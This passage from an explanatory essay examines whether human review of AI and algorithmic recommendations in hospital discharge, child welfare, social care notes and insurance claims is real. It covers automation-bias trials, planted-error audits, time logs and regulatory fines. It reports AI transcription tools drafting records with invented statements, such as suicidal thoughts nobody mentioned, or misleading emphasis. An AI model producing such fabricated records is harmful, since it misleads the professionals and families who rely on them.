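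None of these trials tested a discharge or placement decision. They show that trained professionals often accept wrong advice about a diagnosis, and case managers probably sometimes accept wrong advice too. But the size of the effect could be quite different for them, because social workers may trust their own judgement more than software on questions such as whether a patient can manage stairs or has relatives who can help.

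### A fault at a child-welfare hotline

Staff at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used government records on the family to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. The score combined predictions, made for each child, of whether the county would later remove the child from home and whether someone would report the family again. If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the software labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, but staff could decline it with a supervisor's approval.

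The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some scores. Database searches had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool could score a parent with a long history as if they had none. Most scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the one staff had seen. They could therefore study errors that no ethics committee would have allowed them to plant in real reports of child abuse.

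The study covered 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the tool was introduced. It excluded calls that staff were legally required to send for investigation and calls about families already under investigation. Staff investigated about 45% of calls in both periods, probably because the county had no capacity for more, but the tool affected which calls they chose. Among cases that deserved the mandatory label, the share staff investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

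The staff did not follow the scores blindly. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. They were as likely to investigate cases that should have been labelled mandatory as cases that were, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

They were less good at spotting scores that were too high. Staff investigated 66% of all the cases that the software labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. The difference is in the right direction but fairly small, and there was no such clear pattern below the top scores. One likely reason is that staff needed a supervisor's approval to reject the label. Another is that an unnecessary investigation is easier to defend than a missed case of abuse.

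The follow-up visits suggest that the staff's suspicions were sound. Social workers visited the families in the investigated cases and decided whether to offer services. Among investigated calls with displayed scores between 11 and 15, they offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the model would have calculated with the right data. The staff therefore made up for missing data, which is a different skill from recognising when a properly working model has misjudged a family. The study is still unusually strong evidence that people can catch software errors at work, because the staff were making real decisions and did not know anyone would study them.

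### Could discharge staff have noticed?

Hotline staff had information besides the score. They had heard the caller, and they had the access and time to check the county's records, which still showed the family history that the tool had lost. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider access to this other information a key reason for the result.

A case manager who has a predicted destination and the full hospital record is in a similar position, provided she has time to read the record. She is much worse off if she works from an AI summary, because it replaces the notes that would expose its mistakes. She also has no equivalent of the worried caller a hotline worker always hears from, since nobody rings the hospital about Mr Baird.

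Experience probably mattered too, because the hotline staff had learned to judge calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who started work afterwards would do as well. Hospitals face the same question about case managers who have never planned a discharge without a prediction. They could give new staff some practice by hiding the prediction for part of their training.

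The Allegheny tool displayed a score with no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that if it had listed the facts behind the score, staff might have seen the false zeros and reported the fault, or they might have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records.

The hotline also differs from a ward with a ranked worklist because staff considered every call in the study, including those with the lowest scores, and sent around 30% of the lowest-scoring calls for investigation. On the ward, a social worker might not reach Mrs Baird's name on the list, and so would have no chance to catch an error in her ranking.

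### Errors in social workers' AI notes

Many British councils now use AI transcription tools, which record a conversation and draft the official note. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 councils in England and Scotland in 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care. In CELCIS's webinar for people who work with children, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, described the errors the interviewees reported.

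In the most serious error, which resembled the invented case of Kai, a draft record described suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned in the conversation. The social worker removed the description before the note reached the council's system. Other drafts misspelt names or named the wrong people. CASCAIDr adds that the tools misheard accents and dialects. Some drafts used language about children that one social worker called "horrific", and she spent a lot of time correcting it.

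Some drafts were misleading without containing anything false. Bruff gave the example of a record that focused on the weather or someone's pets instead of the parents' arguments that were distressing their child. A social worker who checks such a draft for false statements could find none and still file a poor record. A draft about the Bairds might give two paragraphs to Mrs Baird's new walking frame and half a line to her husband's tablets.

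Some social workers spent two minutes looking for glaring errors in these drafts, then pasted the text into the council's system. Others went through the drafts line by line and saved no time. CASCAIDr reports that careful checks could take an hour. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, Parker (2026), who also works at the institute, likewise puts the range at minutes to hours. The councils agreed that the social worker was responsible for the record, but there was little consensus on what a proper check involved.

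Nobody in the study said that errors remained in their own records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' work. Perhaps the institute interviewed only careful reviewers, but it is at least as likely that some of them had missed errors without knowing it, so asking reviewers how well they check is a poor way to find out.

The interviews show that false statements appear in drafts and that checks vary widely, but not how often reviewers miss errors. Bruff says that is hard to estimate because councils mostly measure the time the tools save. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* reports that the institute found councils' approach to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch". BASW's *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies* says the institute wants more research on how much oversight is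 enough.

The tools save many staff time, which is why councils want them. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, told the same webinar that staff in a pilot saved up to nine hours a week. His council requires them to edit every note, and managers check that records are personal to the family and don't look as if AI wrote them. The managers' check may improve the style of the records, but a manager who was not at the meeting has no way to recognise a false statement that sounds natural.

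A two-minute check would protect patients even less when a hospital case manager is reading a summary of other people's notes, because she can't compare it with her own memory of the conversation, as a social worker can.

The public may not be able to tell a good check from a bad one. Jed Meers of the University of York described an experiment with English carers, who read about a care assessment in which the social worker took notes by hand or used an AI tool. They rated the process much lower if the description of the AI tool didn't mention that the social worker checked the summary. A single mention of checking was enough to reassure them, even with no indication of how long the check took.

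### Recording one's own view first

A reviewer who writes down her own answer before seeing the software's can't simply use the software's answer as her starting point. The doctors in Chanda's study all wrote down their own answers first, and they still abandoned about a third of their correct ones when CORA wrongly disagreed. No group in the study saw CORA's answer first, so the doctors might have done even worse in that order.

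*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors got the AI's opinion either first or second. Both groups did better than doctors using conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI were not clearly better than the AI alone. These overall scores don't show which order helps doctors resist wrong advice.

Forming a view before seeing the software's suggestion may also have a drawback. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved diagnosis if doctors saw them before forming a view, but made little difference afterwards. People who have already committed to an answer may resist good advice as well as bad.

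The main reason to write down a first view in discharge planning is therefore the record it creates. If Mrs Baird's case manager writes "short-term bed, husband unlikely to cope" and changes it to "home" after seeing the prediction, a colleague can ask what changed her mind. That seems worth a minute of the case manager's time, even though it is uncertain whether the practice reduces errors.

### Showing sources

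Citations make statements quicker to check, but Chanda's results suggest that they also make wrong answers more convincing. The doctors judged whether each source contained enough information to support CORA's answer and then decided whether to change their own answers.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, doctor wrong at first: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
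| CORA wrong, doctor right at first: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The doctors almost never followed wrong advice when its sources looked irrelevant, but they usually did when a source seemed to support it. The second row covers only 48 decisions, so its percentages are rough. The researchers also did not control which answers had convincing sources, and doctors who already believed an answer may have judged its sources generously.

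Chanda and colleagues think the doctors often mistook a source on the right topic for one that proved the answer. Readers of discharge summaries could easily make the same mistake. A nurse's note cited for "lives with husband" may confirm that statement, and the reader may then accept the next one, "has help at home", which the note does not support. The researchers suggest testing designs that show whether a source proves a statement or is only on the same topic. Citations are useful for checking individual facts, but until such designs have been tested, a hospital should not assume that citations make staff more sceptical.

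### Explanations

The American test for decision-support software rests on the assumption that professionals can judge a recommendation better if they can see its basis. Jabbour's trial tested this by showing half of the clinicians heatmaps, coloured overlays that marked the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. For the biased model, some heatmaps highlighted bone density, a sign of age that has nothing to do with pneumonia. Clinicians who saw heatmaps still lost 9.1 points of accuracy, compared with 11.3 for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

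Later work on images supports a similar conclusion. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. An AI prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a visual explanation brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

The format of a language model's written explanation can affect how accurate reviewers are. Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a comment on each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. The other two formats produced no significant gain.

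Radiologists followed GPT-4's errors most often when it gave a list. With that format, 80% of their answers matched its first choice when that choice and the comment on it were both wrong, compared with about 30% for step-by-step reasoning or a plain answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of other possibilities. Mrs Baird's case manager could likewise overlook "home, with someone to look after her husband" if a ranked list of destinations left it out.

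Step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists overall, but they were no less likely to follow wrong advice than when they saw a plain answer. Part of the benefit arose because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned in steps, although the advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this. A radiologist can compare the reasoning with the scan, but a case manager can check it only if it includes a fact she can verify, such as who will help at night.

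### Training and warnings

Everyone in the trial in Pakistan had taken the same course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped. It does show that a large problem remained after 20 hours of training. There is more evidence that professional experience helps. In Dratsch's experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as beginners. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging decisions, also found much less automation bias among doctors with more radiology training, but its sample was small.

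This favours teaching staff discharge planning over teaching them about AI in general. A social worker who has seen many couples like the Bairds knows what to doubt in the phrase "lives with husband", which she would not learn from a course on how language models work.

A plain warning may help a little. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes experiments in which people classified tissue samples with a biased AI, and warnings about its errors reduced the bias they picked up from it. The samples, the diseases and the AI were all fictitious, so that nobody could draw on existing knowledge. Professionals who see the same warning every day may well stop reading it.

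### A second reader

The most direct test of a remedy used other AI models to check the advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 72 doctors trained in using AI to assess six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice for three of them. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and, for each case, the average rating that three models from different families gave its advice, shown as a score and a traffic-light colour. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that these doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

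This evidence is stronger than the evidence for citations or for recording one's own view first, because the researchers planted the errors and assigned the remedy at random. They tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so either could have produced the gain. The method should work best when the error is visible in the text the other models read, so it would probably not help Mrs Baird if no document mentioned her husband's dementia.

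A human second reader could ring Mr Baird, but none of these trials tested one. Allegheny's supervisors were limited second readers, since staff needed their approval only to reject a mandatory label. That rule guards against careless disagreement but makes automation bias slightly more likely. To catch errors the first reviewer accepted, a hospital would have to send the second reader some of the cases in which the reviewer and the software agree.

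A similar trial for discharge would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could take the records of past patients whose home circumstances they knew and remove one crucial fact from some of the AI summaries. They would randomly assign case managers to see the summary alone, with citations, or with a blank heading for help at home, and let them phone an actor playing the relative. The main outcome would be how many case managers called before agreeing to send the patient home.

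## How to tell whether a review took place

A hospital can test its own case managers, but outsiders usually have to rely on the record of each decision. That record consists of a name and a time, and it looks the same whether the case manager reviewed the case carefully or clicked by reflex. This makes a requirement for human review hard to enforce, even when everyone agrees on what it means.

A lawsuit against the American insurer Cigna shows how little patients can find out about how their claims were reviewed. Cigna uses a program called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") to check bills for common tests after patients have had them. The plaintiffs allege that Cigna's doctors used it to reject claims in batches without opening a file. Judge Dale Drozd held in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*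 (2025) that three of the six plaintiffs could not sue over the use of PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had declared that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that nobody had sent one for these patients' claims. The patients alleged that Cigna often concealed its use of the program, but they had no evidence. Cigna may well have been right that it did not use PxDx to deny these claims, but it held all the records that could have settled the question.

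### Two minutes a case

Anyone who knows the number of cases and reviewers can at least work out whether a full review of every case was possible. Suppose a discharge unit gets 400 AI recommendations a day and has two reviewers who each work seven hours. If they take no breaks and make no phone calls, they have 840 minutes between them, or 2.1 minutes per case.

Reading a complicated record takes much longer. Emén, Torsvik and colleagues (2026), in *Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views*, timed 29 doctors as they reviewed the records of three complex patients. Even with a tool that summarised each record and linked to the original notes, the doctors took an average of 24 minutes 20 seconds, including time to write a summary and a follow-up plan. The test had no interruptions. One patient was an 82-year-old man who was the main carer for his wife, who had Alzheimer's disease,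 a situation close to Mrs Baird's. The doctors spent more time on the page about the patient's wishes and social circumstances than on any other.

Simpler tasks take less time. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians needed a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds to read and absorb an invented primary care record. In an older study of ward rounds, *Tablet computers with mobile electronic medical records enhance clinical routine*, hospital doctors with tablets spent 4.6 minutes per patient looking up the record. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* reports that clinicians in outpatient practices spent 3 minutes 4 seconds on the record per visit once they had AI summaries, 18 seconds less than before. The clinicians in the last two studies also saw their patients, so they could ask about anything the record left out.

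| Task | Time per case | Cases two reviewers could cover in a day | Reviewers needed for 400 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex record, with a written summary | 24 min 20 s | about 35 | 24 |
| Invented primary care record | 7 min 8 s | about 118 | 7 |
| Record on a ward round, with a tablet | 4 min 36 s | about 183 | 5 |
| Record for an outpatient visit, with an AI summary | 3 min 4 s | about 274 | 3 |

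Even at the fastest of these speeds, the unit would need a third reviewer, so its two reviewers can't be examining every case properly, whatever the log records. They may still be examining some cases properly, because an average of two minutes could mean ten minutes for each difficult patient and a few seconds for everyone else. The calculation can't identify which patients got the longer review.

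### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers change. Suppose the unit's software is wrong in 10% of cases, or 40 a day, and the reviewers change 3% of its recommendations, or 12 a day. Even if all 12 changes correct an error, 28 of the 40 errors remain. If some of the changes replace a correct recommendation with a wrong one, more of the software's errors remain.

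With better software, the same override rate could mean that the reviewers catch everything:

| Recommendations that are wrong | Errors a day | Errors remaining after 12 overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 28 to 40 |
| 3% | 12 | 0 to 12 |
| 1% | 4 | 0 to 4 |

In the last row, at least eight of the overrides must have spoiled a correct recommendation.

A high override rate is not reassuring either. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites evidence that judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased the number of people in jail. Setting staff a target for overrides would make the rate useless, because they could meet it by changing details that don't matter.

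### Planting errors

The unit can test its reviewers by planting some wrong recommendations among the real ones. Someone outside the review team prepares each case, writes down the correct answer, and makes sure nobody can act on the planted recommendation if a reviewer approves it. One case might be a copy of an old record in which an ambulance note describes a confused husband, but the AI summary reads only "lives with husband". A reviewer would have to open the notes or ring the family to catch the error. The unit should also plant some recommendations that look odd but are correct, to find out whether reviewers reject anything unusual.

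If reviewers catch 45 of 60 planted errors, their detection rate is 75%, but with so few cases chance could have shifted that figure substantially. The standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 60), or about 5.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 11 points either way. The Wilson method, which is more reliable for small samples, gives a 95% interval of about 63% to 84%. This is precise enough to distinguish a working review from reflexive approval, but not to rank two similar wards. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 290 planted errors.

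The results are far too imprecise to judge individual reviewers. If a reviewer caught seven out of ten, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 89%, so a manager who disciplined her for missing three might be punishing her for bad luck.

A hospital can also use the catch rate to estimate the software's error rate from the override rate. If reviewers catch 75% of errors and rarely spoil a correct recommendation, an override rate of 3% suggests that the software is wrong in about 4% of cases (3 ÷ 0.75). Reviewers would then miss about four errors a day. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If a hospital plants only obvious errors, such as absurd dates and wrong names, it will overestimate the catch rate and underestimate the software's error rate.

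Planting one error a day for 60 working days would add 60 cases to 24,000 real ones. Someone would have to write them, but the reviewers would lose only a few minutes a day. Staff who know about the planted cases will probably check more carefully. That would make the result less typical of ordinary work, but it would be good for patients during the audit.

### Second reviews, logs and outcomes

A blind second review can find errors that nobody thought to plant. Another professional decides a random sample of cases without seeing the software's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. Some disagreement is normal. In the German study, the geriatricians would have sent 27% of patients somewhere else. But if independent reviewers differ from the software in 20% of cases and the unit's own reviewers change only 3% of its recommendations, they are probably deferring to the software.

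California's health plan regulator, the Department of Managed Health Care (DMHC), also re-examined a sample of the insurer Aetna's refusals to pay for emergency care. It found that 93% were wrong, according to Healthcare Dive. Aetna had applied its own national standard instead of California's broader one (DMHC, 2020). A careful reviewer using Aetna's standard would have made the same mistakes, so a second review is better at finding wrong decisions than at showing whether anyone read the file.

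Time logs are good evidence of whether a review took place. Cigna's internal records, which ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained for a 2023 investigation, showed that its doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months through its claim-review system, PxDx. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the same period. Even if she had done nothing else for seven hours every working day, she would have had about eight seconds per claim. A former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds to process 50 claims.

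Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Cigna (2023) also says that PxDx is ordinary software that matches billing codes, not AI, and that most patients pay nothing extra. Those points are relevant to how much harm PxDx did, but they don't explain how a doctor could assess a claim in 1.2 seconds.

Logs can rule out a review more easily than they can confirm one. Emén and colleagues point out that their logs recorded how long each page stayed open, not whether the doctor was reading it. A reviewer who knows that managers check the times can leave a record open without reading it. Logging which notes she opens also helps. The doctors in that study opened 8.3 clinical notes per review on average, so a unit whose reviewers almost never open one has a problem.

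A hospital can also follow up the patients whose recommendations reviewers changed. If the software predicted "home" for Mrs Baird and the case manager chose a short-term bed, someone should find out a month later whether she got home and how her husband managed. One case proves little, because nobody knows what would have happened if she had gone straight home. Reviewers also tend to override the software for patients at higher risk, so simply comparing outcomes would make their decisions look worse than they were. The hospital should follow up accepted recommendations too, since any errors the reviewers missed will be among them.

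### Saving what the reviewer saw

Patient records change after a decision. If someone adds Mr Baird's dementia to his wife's record on Sunday, investigators a month later may assume that the case manager overlooked it on Friday. A saved copy of the case manager's screen from Friday would show that the dementia had not yet been recorded. The copy should include the recommendation, the summary, the notes available at the time and the version of the software.

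Knight argues in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* that most health plans can produce a log entry showing that somebody looked at a case, but far fewer can reconstruct the data and rules behind the decision. The article comes from CureIS Healthcare, a vendor with an interest in selling better records, but the argument is sound. A saved copy of the data and rules protects careful reviewers as well as patients, because it can show that the software or the hospital did not give them the crucial fact.

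The record should also state who reviewed the case, when, and what power they had to change the result. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, a 2026 paper on the governance of clinical AI, recommends this. Hospitals would then be storing more sensitive data about patients and staff, so they would have to limit who could see it and how long they kept it.

### The charge of false assurance

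Green thinks the requirement for human oversight is part of the problem. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals on government algorithms. Some restrict only fully automated decisions, others preserve the official's discretion, and the strictest demand "meaningful" oversight. Green concludes that officials can't reliably do what any of these policies expect, based on research on automation bias and on how poorly people judge when to override an algorithm.

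If that is right, a review requirement can leave people worse off than no requirement. An agency may adopt a poor algorithm because it believes staff will catch the mistakes, then blame the staff when they don't. Green cites a 2016 ruling in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing. The court had doubts about the score's accuracy and fairness, but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. Green says agencies should improve an algorithm that needs frequent overrides, or stop using it.

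Doctors have made the same criticism of health care. *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) summarises a June 2026 *Lancet* article in which Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues call human-in-the-loop oversight "symbolic reassurance". They argue that clinicians' working constraints prevent them from seriously questioning the software, and that a single reviewer is unlikely to notice harms that fall mainly on particular groups of patients. They want the organisations that design and use the tools to carry more of the liability, and communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems.

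*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *BMJ*, 2026) describes a doctor who thinks a thyroid lump is a harmless cyst when the AI flags it as probable cancer. Overriding the AI means writing a justification and risking a lawsuit if the software was right. Accepting the flag may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but that decision is easier to defend.

Some hospital executives say they can't check everything. Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care told a conference in April 2026 that keeping a human in the loop is neither feasible nor necessary in every instance, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*. Sri Adusumalli of Penn Medicine said that people are "terrible at vigilance" and that "there are not enough humans". Executives have a financial reason to prefer fewer reviewers, but the arithmetic of the 400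 recommendations supports their claim.

### Replies to the criticism

Much of Green's evidence comes from criminal justice and from experiments in which people had little useful information beyond the algorithm's advice. A case manager who rings Mr Baird has a fact the software lacks. Green also acknowledges that staff at the Allegheny child-welfare hotline corrected many of the tool's errors. Green's general conclusion is therefore too pessimistic for discharge, at least where reviewers have time to make such a call.

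Others reply that hospitals have not given oversight a fair chance. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a 2026 commentary recommending that hospitals plan for the conditions a real review needs, such as time and authority, from buying a tool until retiring it. This is sensible, though a hospital could claim to meet every condition and still have reviewers who miss most errors.

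The two sides agree more than they seem to, because Green does not want to leave decisions to software alone. Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and get approval through a public process. A trial with planted errors could supply that evidence. If reviewers in the trial caught only a fifth of the errors, the hospital could not honestly call their review a safeguard.

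Scaling review to risk is the most practical answer to the shortage of reviewers. The EU AI Act requires oversight to be proportionate to risk and context, according to *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*. That paper describes software for prostate scans that rules out disease only under cautious criteria and sends uncertain scans to a person. Reviewers in the invented unit could spend 30 seconds on each of 360 routine recommendations, or three hours in total, which would leave 16.5 minutes for each of the other 40.

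Choosing the 40 by the software's confidence would leave Mrs Baird out. It would be safer to choose by what could go wrong, so that reviewers always examine a first move to a care home, an end to coverage, or the discharge of anyone who lives with a frail relative. They should also fully review a few randomly chosen routine cases to test the selection rule.

A thirty-second check is still not a review. A hospital that uses this method should admit that it has largely automated the 360 decisions and give those patients any safeguards the law requires for automated decisions. Some laws prohibit the method in certain cases. Under Arizona's law on denials, for example, an insurer could use it to approve claims but not to refuse them on medical grounds.

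### Who can enforce the requirement

Employers are in the best position to enforce review, because they hold the logs, set the caseloads and can plant errors to test reviewers. They also have reasons not to look closely, since a poor result would mean hiring more reviewers and could help a patient who sued. According to ProPublica, Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards on the PxDx cases they had cleared. It could have used the same data to find doctors who approved denials too fast to have reviewed them.

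Licensing boards can discipline a doctor, nurse or social worker who signs without reading. But if a board punishes only the reviewer, the next person in the job will have the same unreasonable workload.

Accreditors mostly look at an organisation's procedures. Their approval has more force when the law requires it for doing business. In California's workers' compensation system, organisations that review treatment requests need accreditation from URAC, and the California Department of Industrial Relations lists a $10,000 penalty for operating without it. The penalty for modifying or denying treatment without an approved review plan is $30,000. The California Department of Insurance's *Instructions for Utilization Review Policies and Procedures Filings* (2026) required health insurers in the state to file their written review procedures by 1 August 2026. Regulators can find bad rules in such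 filings, but can't tell from them whether staff follow the procedures.

Insurance regulators can inspect files and impose fines, and some have penalised insurers for the lack of a real review. The DMHC announced a $500,000 fine against Cigna in October 2025. According to Becker's *12 payers recently fined by states*, Cigna had denied claims as "not medically necessary" without a physician exercising clinical judgement. The Texas Department of Insurance fined Cigna $50,000 for violations that included failing to appropriately use a practising physician or other provider to decide whether care was medically necessary. In a related case about payments to doctors, Maryland fined Cigna $80,000 and ordered it to stop automatically reducing certain bills, according to ADA News' *Maryland orders Cigna to stop automatic downcoding, issues $80,000 fine*.

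These are small sums for a large insurer. ProPublica reports that Cigna expected to save $2.4 million a year by adding one nerve test to the PxDx list. The California fine equals about two and a half months of that saving. An order to stop the practice or reopen past denials would probably deter an insurer more than a fine of this size.

Regulators also tend to check the steps that leave a record. In an order on the insurer Memorial Hermann, the Texas Department of Insurance (2026) reports that in five of 36 sampled denials, the insurer had not first given the patient's doctor a reasonable chance to discuss the treatment. An examiner can tell from the file whether the doctor had that chance much more easily than whether a reviewer thought about the case.

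Even these checks depend on the insurer's cooperation. In September 2026 California fined Blue Shield of California $800,000 for delays in resolving members' complaints, according to DMHC's *California fines Blue Shield of California $800,000* (2026). The insurer had failed 121 times to answer the regulator's inquiries properly or on time, which made it harder for the regulator to assess the complaints, according to Becker's *Blue Shield of California fined $800K over delayed member complaint resolution*.

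Courts can order an insurer to hand over its records, as one did with UnitedHealth, and can decide what the insurer's promises mean. Cigna's plan documents said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that PxDx met this condition because its doctors controlled the program. According to Hilton (2025), in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, Judge Drozd rejected that reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He let part of the case continue on that basis but did not find that Cigna had done what the plaintiffs alleged.

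The ruling helps only patients who can show that an algorithm handled their claims. Lawmakers could help the others by moving the burden of proof to the insurer or hospital. If it could not produce a saved copy of what the reviewer saw, a log of what she opened, and her reasons, the law could presume that no review took place. Mrs Baird, who never saw the reviewer's screen, would then not have to prove what happened on it.
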